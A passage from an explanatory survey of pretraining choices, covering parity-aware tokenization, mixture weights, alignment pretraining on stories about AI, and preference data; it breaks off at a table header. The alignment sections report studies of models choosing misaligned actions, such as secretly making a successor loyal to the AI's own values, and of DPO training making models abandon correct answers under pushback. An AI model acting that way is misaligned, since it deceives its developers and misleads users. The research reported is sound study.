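Ordinary byte-pair encoding tries to represent the whole sample in as few tokens as possible. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, propose a different objective. Let CR be the compression rate, the amount of text per token, and m a list of merges of a fixed length. The two objectives are then

- ordinary: choose m to maximise CR(all the text)
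- parity-aware: choose m to maximise the lowest CR(L) of any language L

Neither method searches every possible list. Before each merge, the parity-aware program checks which language needs the most tokens for the same set of translated sentences. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text.

In the example, Swahili starts with ten letters for the two words and English with nine, so the first merge is m–a. English is now behind and gets m–i. If Swahili goes first whenever the two are level, it receives four of the seven merges and English three. The English words end up with six tokens and the Swahili words with five:

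| | Ordinary | Parity-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for "milk" and "water" | 2 | 6 |
| Tokens for "maziwa" and "maji" | 9 | 5 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 11 | 11 |
| Tokens for the whole sample of 110 words | 146 | 284 |

The worse-off language now needs six tokens instead of nine, but the whole sample needs almost twice as many as before. The effect is this large because there are only seven merges. Choosing between the two objectives is therefore a value choice.

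To measure inequality across many languages, researchers use the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Meister (2026) includes it in *TokEval*, a collection of tests for tokenizers, as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where cᵢ is the number of tokens language i needs per line of parallel text, n is the number of languages and μ is the average of the cᵢ. Zero means that every language needs the same number. In the example, G is 14/44 ≈ 0.32 with the ordinary method and 2/44 ≈ 0.05 with the parity-aware one. The coefficient ignores the general level, so a tokenizer that needed a hundred tokens per line in every language would score a perfect zero.

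Foroutan and colleagues reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 with 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000, while average compression stayed the same. They also trained models with three billion parameters using a milder version, in which half the merges follow the ordinary rule. These models scored higher than models using the ordinary tokenizer in 14 languages and lower in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error.

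The method seems to add almost no tokens partly because they measured compression on the same sentences in all 30 languages, so every language counted equally, as in the row of the table where both sums are 11. In training, the total depends on how much text developers use in each language. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, about 90% of the training text was English, and the parity-aware tokenizer raised the total from 72 to 82 billion tokens and training time from 68 to 87 hours. It lowered the average premium from 1.73 to 1.24. However, the resulting model did slightly worse on English tests, which might be acceptable, and it also scored lower on all three multilingual tests and on translation into the region's other languages. Lee and colleagues still recommend the tokenizer as the default for the region because it makes costs much more equal.

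Meister, who helped develop the parity-aware method, found something similar when training models with 46 different tokenizers. A parity-aware tokenizer had the lowest Gini coefficient, but the model trained with it was one of the worst at predicting text among models with comparable tokenizers. Meister suggests, but has not tested, that the tokenizer reserves many tokens for languages that rarely appear in pretraining, so the model gets little practice with them. If so, making the vocabulary fair also requires changing the mix of languages in the pretraining data to match.

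Developers can also use separate merges for different languages. Altıntaş and Raffel gave each of 21 languages its own tokenizer, with 8,000 tokens and its own splitting rules, and combined the tokens into a vocabulary of about 120,000. A model with a billion parameters trained this way outperformed one with Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of the languages and did about as well in English. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Giving every language 8,000 tokens is also a choice, and they note that a developer could divide the vocabulary by other criteria.

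### Higher cost or worse answers?

Models answer worse in languages with high token counts. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects and ran a separate regression for each of the 50 combinations. In all 50, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. But a language that is rare online gets little training text as well as few tokens of its own, and the lack of training text alone could explain the poor answers, as *The Token Tax* acknowledges.

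Experiments that change only the tokenizer are more informative. In the two studies of parity-aware encoding, much lower premiums did not reliably improve answers. The gains in Altıntaş and Raffel's experiment are harder to attribute, since an ordinary tokenizer trained on the same mixture of languages as the model also beat Llama 3's in most languages. So the premium is good evidence of what users pay, but poor evidence of how well the model will answer them. Long conversations and documents are an exception. Because Tamil text takes more tokens, a Tamil speaker runs out of context window sooner, and the model then has less information to use.

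Where a tokenizer splits text can matter even when the number of tokens is unimportant. Meister cites an experiment by Singh and Strouse in which changing how the tokenizer groups digits changed accuracy in mathematics by about 20%. A provider could remove the extra charge for Amharic by lowering its price per token, but processing would still take longer and less text would still fit in the context window.

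### Doing without a vocabulary

Some models read bytes directly, so their developers don't have to choose a vocabulary, but these models still treat languages unequally. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and two or more for a letter in most other scripts. Arnett and colleagues report that Burmese needs 3.51 times as many bytes as English for the same content, and Shan, another language of Myanmar, needs 3.94 times as many. How text is split then depends on a standard that was designed without language models in mind, rather than on the developer. Byte sequences are also much longer than token sequences, which makes training and use more expensive.

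The Byte Latent Transformer shortens byte sequences by grouping bytes into patches. A small model estimates how hard the next byte is to predict, which determines where each new patch begins. The splits therefore depend on the text used to train the small model rather than on hand-written rules. Lee and colleagues trained it on the same mostly English data as their other tokenizers and got an average premium of 2.87, the highest in their comparison. They attribute this to the small model having seen too little text in other scripts to predict it well.

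They also tested a method called MYTE, which gives short codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. It had an average premium of only 1.23 and produced the best translations, but training took 300 hours, compared with 68 for the ordinary tokenizer. MYTE also needs a list of morphemes for each language, so someone has to decide which languages get one.

Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that reading bytes moves the design of the tokenizer elsewhere rather than eliminating it. This can make the decision harder to examine, because a vocabulary is a list that people can read, while the boundaries in the Byte Latent Transformer depend on the parameters of another network.

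### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders can examine tokenizers more easily than any other part of training. A tokenizer is a small file that runs on a laptop, always splits a given text the same way and can be used without access to the model. Even companies that keep their models closed have often released their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs. Outsiders could therefore make most of the measurements above, but few could have examined the pages a company's quality filter removed.

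A released tokenizer can also reveal what text its makers trained it on. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the ordered list of merges, since each merge must have been the most frequent pair at that moment. In the example, an outsider sees that the first merge was m–i and wants to know α, the share of English words in the sample. In 100 words of typical English, m–i occurs 60 times and w–a 40 times. In 100 words of typical Swahili, m–i never occurs and w–a occurs 60 times. Since m–i came first, it was at least as frequent as w–a:

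60α ≥ 40α + 60(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.75, so at least three quarters of the words were English. The true share is 100/110, or 91%. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, and each merge gives one such inequality for every pair it beat. The outsider's counts never match the original text exactly, so the inequalities may contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore used a program to find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

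The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of text. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language, compared with about 12 points for random guesses. The error rose to about 1.7 points when they took their counts from Wikipedia but the tokenizers were trained on general web pages. Real cases are probably closer to this one, because an outsider doesn't know where the company got its text.

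An estimated 99% of the training text for GPT-2's tokenizer was English. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, the estimates were 63% computer code and only 3% non-English text. The non-English share rose to 39% for GPT-4o's. The first Llama's tokenizer was trained on practically no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. These estimates describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. For example, books made up an estimated 23% of the text for Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's pretraining data.

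Companies can release a working tokenizer while withholding the order of its merges, which outsiders can use to estimate the makeup of its training data. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a tokenizer can work from its vocabulary alone. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, estimates based on the vocabulary without the merges were off by about 5 points.

Some companies now release less than that. Anthropic published the tokenizer for its first two generations of Claude, which Hayase and colleagues estimate was trained mostly on code, but has kept later ones closed. *Language Equality has a Price* notes that outsiders can only send a text to Claude Opus 4.8's tokenizer and receive the number of tokens. They can calculate a premium from that number, but they can't see where the text is split. They also have to trust the count, which they could check if the tokenizer were public. In *The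 Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), the figures a service reported for Llama 4 on Ukrainian news were within 2% of those from the released tokenizer.

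## Setting the proportions of the training data

Once the text is clean and split into tokens, developers decide what share of the training each source, language or subject gets. They may show the model some texts several times, which is called upsampling, and leave most of another source unused. These shares, called mixture weights, influence whose text the model predicts well when it can't predict everything well.

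### Whose errors count most

Suppose there are m sources, and L_i(θ) is the model's average loss on text from source i. If a share k_i of the training tokens comes from source i, pretraining minimises

L(θ) = k₁L₁(θ) + k₂L₂(θ) + … + k_mL_m(θ)

where the shares add up to 1. All the sources use the same parameters θ, so an adjustment that helps with one can hurt another. Imagine an adjustment that lowers the loss on English by 0.02 and raises the loss on Swahili by 0.10. If English has 90% of the training and Swahili 10%, the total changes by −0.018 + 0.010 = −0.008, and training makes the adjustment. With 80% and 20%, it changes by −0.016 + 0.020 = +0.004, and training avoids it. At 90% and 10%, an increase in the English loss counts nine times as much as an equal increase in the Swahili loss. The weights work like the two costs in the harm filter, except that they apply to groups of text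 and not to kinds of mistake.

Developers rarely keep the proportions in which they collected the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives both sets of figures:

| Source | Share of tokens collected | Share of training | Tokens used per token collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
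| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with typeset formulas | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

A token from the mathematical pages appeared about eight times as often as one from the general web pages. The developers had also removed non-English web pages and PDFs, so other languages had a weight close to zero before anyone discussed proportions.

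### One number for a hundred languages

Developers of multilingual models have often set each language's share of the training data with a single number, α. A language with n units of text gets a share proportional to n^α. At α = 1, every language keeps the share it has in the collection, and at α = 0, all languages get equal shares.

If one language has 1,000 units of data and another has 10, raising each amount to the power α = 0.3 gives 1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.94 and 10^0.3 ≈ 2.00. The smaller language therefore gets 2.00/9.94, or about 20%, of a training run of 1,010 units.

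| α | Larger language | Smaller language | Passes over the smaller collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 4% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 |

*mT5* (2020), the paper on a multilingual model from Google, calls the choice "a zero-sum game". If a small language comes up too often, the model starts to memorise its few texts, and if a large one comes up too seldom, the model learns it badly. Google's researchers tried α values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and settled on 0.3 as a reasonable compromise between large and small languages. Experiments like these can show how well the model handles each language at each setting, but they can't determine how much accuracy in English a gain in Yoruba is worth, so setting this single number is a value choice.

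The setting is also easy to record wrongly. Google's choice followed the precedent of XLM-R, a model covering 100 languages, whose developers had reported using 0.3. According to *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), a study that rebuilt the model, they had actually used 0.7. Changing 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the smaller language's share in the example from 20% to 4%. A table in *UniMax* (2023) still lists XLM-R with the setting that corresponds to 0.3.

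Twenty passes over the same text are also a poor substitute for more text. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes did almost no harm. *UniMax* therefore divides the training as evenly as possible between languages but never uses a language's text more than N times. With N = 4, the smaller language in the example gets 40 of the 1,010 units, or 4%, and the larger one gets the rest. A developer who wants to give the smaller language more has to find more text. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, pretraining on the Swahili or Urdu Wikipedia was about as good as no pretraining, probably because these collections are so small. Pretraining on crawled text, by contrast, improved results by up to 10 points.

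### How developers find the weights

In principle, a developer could look for the best weights by solving two problems, one inside the other. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of the subject, writes θ(k) for the parameters that training produces with the weights k. The developer then wants

the k that minimises L_val(θ(k))

where L_val is the loss on some evaluation text that was not in the training data. Nobody can solve this directly for a large model, because trying out each k means training the model again. The formula also contains a second loss, L_val, and someone has to decide what goes into it.

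For GPT-3, OpenAI set the weights by hand, based on the size of each source and how important its staff expected it to be. In 2023, Xie and colleagues proposed a method called DoReMi that looks after the source the model handles worst. It first trains a small reference model and then a second small model, whose weights change during training. The objective is

min over θ, max over k of Σ k_i [L_i(θ) − L_i(reference)]

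If the reference model has a loss of 2.0 on encyclopedia articles and 3.0 on forum posts, and the second model has losses of 2.1 and 3.4, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, so the weight on forum posts goes up. DoReMi compares gaps because some text is harder for any model to predict. The weights, averaged over the whole run, become the proportions of the large model's training data.

Like the parity-aware tokenizer, DoReMi prioritizes the worst-off group, but someone has to decide what counts as a group. If "forum posts" covers both a large English forum and a small Welsh one, the method can't detect that the model is doing badly only on the Welsh posts. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply throughout training and take very long to settle.

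Many developers now use a simpler approach, in which they train many tiny models on different mixtures and see which do best on a set of tests. Chen and colleagues developed the version behind Olmo 3:

1. Train a "swarm" of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with different proportions. The Olmo 3 team used about five models per source or subject.
2. Measure each model's loss on every test task, meaning how improbable it finds the right answer.
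3. For each task i, fit a formula that predicts this loss from the weights k: loss_i(k) = c_i + e^(a_i·k), where c_i and a_i are numbers estimated from the swarm.
4. Find the weights that minimise the average predicted loss over all tasks, without using any source more often than a fixed limit. A small penalty keeps them from straying too far from the original proportions.

The tiny models predict fairly well how the mixtures will rank in larger models. When Chen and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on the same mixtures, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best mixture may still change as models grow.

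### Whoever picks the tests picks the mixture

In step 4, test results replace the judgement developers used when they set the weights by hand. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering, all weighted equally. The resulting mixture for Olmo 3 greatly increased the share of web pages about science, mathematics, technology and software development. Results were better than with the original proportions on most of the tests, and only slightly worse on 13 of the 54 tasks.

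A subject can get its share of the training data indirectly, as literature did. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit on repeats, software development took a larger share and literature a smaller one. They conclude that literature had mostly been filling space left by a shortage of more useful text. Literature might have been included on its own merits if the tests had covered storytelling.

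The number of tests for each skill can also affect which mixture is chosen. Suppose mixture A gives a loss of 0.70 on coding and 0.90 on stories, and mixture B gives 0.80 and 0.78. With one test of each kind, B has the lower average loss, 0.79 against 0.80. If the coding test comes in three programming languages and each version counts separately, A has the lower average, 0.75 against 0.795. Chen and colleagues count such parts as separate tasks. When the Olmo 3 team replaced the tests with sets that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, they got different mixtures, each better at what its set emphasised.

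*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, makes the dependence on tests explicit. Its method chooses individual web pages instead of setting proportions. It ranks pages by how closely they resemble the questions in a chosen benchmark, a standard test for models, and usually keeps the top 10% of the text. The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters, each aimed at one of ten benchmarks. The model aimed at HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 61.5% on it but 15.6% on TriviaQA, a quiz. The model aimed at TriviaQA scored 48.8% on the quiz and 50.4% on HellaSwag.

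Aiming at all ten benchmarks together avoided such extremes but led to lower scores on other benchmarks. In a longer training run, the model aimed at all ten averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for a model trained with a standard quality filter. On 39 other benchmarks, it averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the standard filter. A model aimed at those 39 averaged 46.4% on them and still averaged 65.0% on the original ten.

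Broad sets of tests are therefore better guides than narrow ones, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's values. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* likewise found that its mixtures did best on benchmarks it had not used to choose them. A developer who uses a broad set avoids a technical mistake but still has to decide what belongs in it. If the set contains no questions in Yoruba and no letters to a landlord, a text's usefulness for either will not affect whether the search keeps it.

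The effect of a source can also be hard to predict from its subject. In the Apple study, choosing web pages that resembled a collection of mathematics exercises raised the average on the ten general benchmarks from 56.0% to 60.4%, while choosing pages that resembled English Wikipedia left it almost unchanged, at 55.9%. So a developer who gives mathematics a larger share isn't necessarily favouring mathematicians.

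### The last stage of pretraining

Developers now often end pretraining with a short stage called midtraining, in which they change the proportions sharply. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion before it. About 19% of these tokens were mathematics, 20% code, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked-out reasoning and 6% instructions with responses. Other models had written most of this material, except for half of the code, so a new model can also inherit those models' tendencies during midtraining.

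A source that would have no noticeable effect among trillions of tokens can have one here, so the choice takes little compute to test. The Olmo 3 team mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate source with 5 billion from the web, continued training an existing model on them, and compared the result with training on web text alone. They ran 80 such trials for mathematics. One successful source began with the 7,500 practice problems that accompany MATH, a benchmark the team had already used to help choose the proportions of existing text. The team had a model write 100 new problems modeled on each one, and training on the results raised the score on MATH by 13 points.

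### Training on stories about AI

Developers can set the proportions to shape a model's conduct as well as its ability. The web contains a lot of material about AI, including films about murderous computers and research papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on this material and then told that it is an AI might behave like the AIs described there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They varied only the text about AI.

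One model learned from the ordinary text. A second learned from the same text, but with documents about AI replaced by repeats of other documents. A list of terms flagged the documents to remove, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's set showed an AI misbehaving in a difficult situation, and the other's showed it behaving well. Both sets included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

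The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, and recorded how often it chose the "misaligned" action, the one that went against what the AI's developers or users wanted. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Language models had written the invented documents based on 2,671 of these questions, with almost 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents.

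| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| About 1% misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions are the fairer test, since a model could do well on the others by repeating what the AI did in a similar training story. Adding good examples clearly improved the answers to the held-out questions, while adding bad ones had no effect. The evidence that writing about misbehaving AI does harm therefore comes mainly from filtering it out, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI.

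The two-choice format limits what the percentages mean. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% looks more like random choice than a preference for the treacherous option. Tice and colleagues averaged over eight versions of the prompt, with the answers in both orders, which rules out a habit of always picking the first. They acknowledge that choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting in a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to do.

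They then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Post-training had narrowed the gap but not closed it. Some of the post-training material was about safety, but the safety conversations mostly concerned users with harmful requests rather than an AI that might seek power, so more closely targeted post-training might have narrowed the gap further.

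With the good examples, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, from 49% to 45%. Most of the drop came from two reasoning tests, where scores fell by 11 points each. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and can't say how much of the drop was due to chance.

Another model saw the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, with less than a tenth as many tokens of them. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. It averaged 47% on the ability tests. If that result holds for larger models, a developer could add such a tendency to an existing model at little expense.

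The ordinary model's choices reflect values inherited from text by novelists and safety researchers who did not intend to teach a machine how to behave. A developer who adds examples of good conduct has to decide what good conduct is. In the question about the successor, the answer treated as right is to obey the developers' specification, but someone who distrusts those developers might disagree.

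### When bad examples help

After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, though more than the one given good examples. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which models copy what they read. But when the researchers added the bad examples only late in training, the harm survived post-training.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make bad conduct easier for post-training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found something similar with insults and slurs. Li's group trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered collection of web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 text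 the same, so any harm could not come from having less of it.

As expected, the models with more 4chan text initially wrote more toxic text. The researchers then tried several ways of correcting them. One was steering, which finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. These are the average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one of their two sets of prompts:

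| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The order reverses with every correction, although the difference is small for two of them. Strong steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 for the model with 4chan text. Weak steering raised that model's loss only to 2.65, and still left it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, whose loss was 2.88. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and shrank at higher proportions.

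Li and colleagues explain this with the geometry of learned representations. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

E_i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Entanglement is 0 when a feature is independent of all others and 1 when it shares a direction with one of them. In a toy network, features became less entangled as they became more common in the training data. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, medical vocabulary, pushing the network away from one also damages the other. The researchers didn't measure entanglement directly in the real models, but simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the models' internal activity more accurately after the models had been trained on 4chan. That fits their explanation, and also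 the earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the invented documents on a much stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. It compared three versions of the model. After pretraining, one was trained on 230,000 of the good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but no safety training, which could have hidden a difference between them.

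On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On more realistic tests, the order disappeared. In conversations, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents. In tasks where a model could cheat or secretly break rules, the models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may help a model recognize such failures, so that it learns better conduct faster in later training.

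This counts against the idea that a small share of good stories can make a strong model trustworthy. It doesn't show that early training is unimportant, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and used 340 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues spread more than 5 billion tokens over the whole run.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) found that introducing values early in pretraining can work better than adding them at the end. The researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which an assistant responds to the text in the first person according to a set of written values. The comments increased the number of tokens by only 0.55%. One model with three billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments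 only at the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the first model made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the second. The difference had been about 4 points with a smaller model and 100 billion tokens. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones at getting a model to resist users who try to trick it into helping with something harmful.

The advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples were in the same style as the comments, and was largely lost with conventional ones. The tests used fixed options, and the researchers trained each version only once, so it is too early to say whether the benefit of the early start would last through the much heavier post-training of a commercial model.

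### Does a proportion express a value?

A language's share of the training data affects its speakers fairly directly. Raising the share of Swahili makes errors in Swahili count for more, at least until training repeats the same pages too often. A developer who raises that share can say that the choice favours Swahili speakers.

The link between a text's share of the training data and the developer's values is much weaker for text that shows how someone behaves. A developer might make 4chan a tenth of the training data to make the finished model politer, even though the choice would look like approval of 4chan. Mixture weights determine which text a model should be able to predict, and learning to predict abuse can help a model avoid producing it. To infer the developer's values from the proportions, someone would also need to know when the text was used in training and what post-training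 followed.

Choosing the 10% can still be a value choice, because it benefits some people and harms others. Users of the corrected model would encounter less abuse, but anyone who downloaded the base model and used it uncorrected would encounter more. A company that never releases its base models has less reason to worry about this harm than one that does.

The methods can also promote values that are much more disputed than honesty. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses late training on documents to promote values about the treatment of animals, and argues that such documents are especially effective compared with examples of instructions and answers. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer might both want an honest chatbot, but they would probably disagree about how much of the training data those documents should make up.

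## Preference data and reward models

Training documents shape a model's conduct only indirectly, because a base model only continues text. If someone asks it how to get wine out of a wool jumper, it may answer, or it may write four more questions like those on household forums. In post-training, developers first show the model examples of good conversations and then have judges compare its answers. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains that comparisons are useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either. They can do this even for a poem or a piece of advice, where no answer is simply correct.

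### From comparisons to scores

A judge reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt with one answer and produces a single number, the reward r. To link choices to rewards, developers usually use the formula that Bobu's group applied to the robot's feature traces, which Bradley and Terry had published in 1952:

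P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as for the harm filter. If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the formula predicts that judges will pick A 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. Training lowers the average loss by raising the rewards of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones, most strongly where the current prediction was wrong.

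The developers then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the ideal result as

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model would give a frank answer 10% of the time and an evasive one 90% of the time, and the frank answer's reward is 2 points higher. With β = 1, the frank answer's share rises to 45%, and with β = 2 to 86%. Developers set β, and with it how far the judges' choices can override what the model learned earlier.

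Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable it has become since the start of this training.

Others use a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, cites evidence that such models handle new cases better than Bradley–Terry models. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores the helpfulness of each and then ranks them. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared every new answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 and averaged the scores on several written criteria. All these methods still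 learn from somebody's comparisons, and the developers must decide how to obtain them.

### Which prompts and which answers

Developers first decide which prompts the model will answer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the documentation for six families of models, reports that about 41,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came from OpenAI's customers and about 10,000 from the hired judges. Anthropic and Meta had their judges write prompts as they went along, and for one part of its data Anthropic asked them to provoke the model into harmful answers. Customers trying out a new product and workers paid to think of questions will bring up different subjects, and people who do neither have no influence on which prompts are used to train the reward model.

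Developers also choose how to generate the answers, which limits what a judge's choice can reveal. If both answers to a question about marriage take a secular view, no choice between them can show whether the judge would have liked a religious one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, therefore distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its judges express. They find both with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a few active features, which people can then try to name:

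1. Convert both answers in each pair to lists of numbers with a text embedding, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
3. Show a language model some pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe what sets the two answers apart. Drop any description that doesn't fit other pairs.
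4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

The first three steps ignore the judges' choices, so a developer could run them before paying for any.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used datasets, after removing questions with objectively right answers. Even with so few features per pair, they predicted the judges' choices fairly well, achieving on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They also used a model to compare the features with 5,000 explanations that judges had written for their choices. In this comparison, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. But the features are correlations, so they may only accompany whatever the judges were responding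 to.

Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show that what preference data can measure depends on how the answers are generated. Both gave people the same instructions for holding conversations about values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 models, and these differ mostly in style, tone and whether they discuss a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values. These are more uniform in style but differ in what they recommend, for example practical steps or a change of attitude. A developer can therefore use PRISM to learn whether people want a chatbot to discuss abortion, while Community Alignment is more informative about what kind of advice they want.

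The choice of models that write the answers can also have effects that are not visible in the answers. *Olmo 3* found that DPO worked well only when the chosen answer was clearly better than the rejected one. For 125,000 pairs, it used no judge and treated an answer from Qwen3-32B as better than one from a model about a fiftieth of its size. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

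Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how this affected the smaller Olmo 3 model's tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. When they trained only on the pairs without a judge, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

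None of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the data showed the model giving in to a false claim. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. But Qwen3-32B was itself 22.5 times as likely to give in as its small counterpart, and DPO trains a model on whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Across 15 models that Blank and colleagues trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced this behavior.

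This is a clear example of an inherited value. The team had decided that larger models write better answers, which is usually true, and had no reason to expect that decision to affect how the model deals with contradiction.

### Who judges, and what they are asked

Developers published more about their judges in 2022 than they have since. Chalkidis collected details about the judges for InstructGPT and for HH-RLHF, the dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released from its early work on Claude. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the judges for the Community Alignment dataset.

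| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
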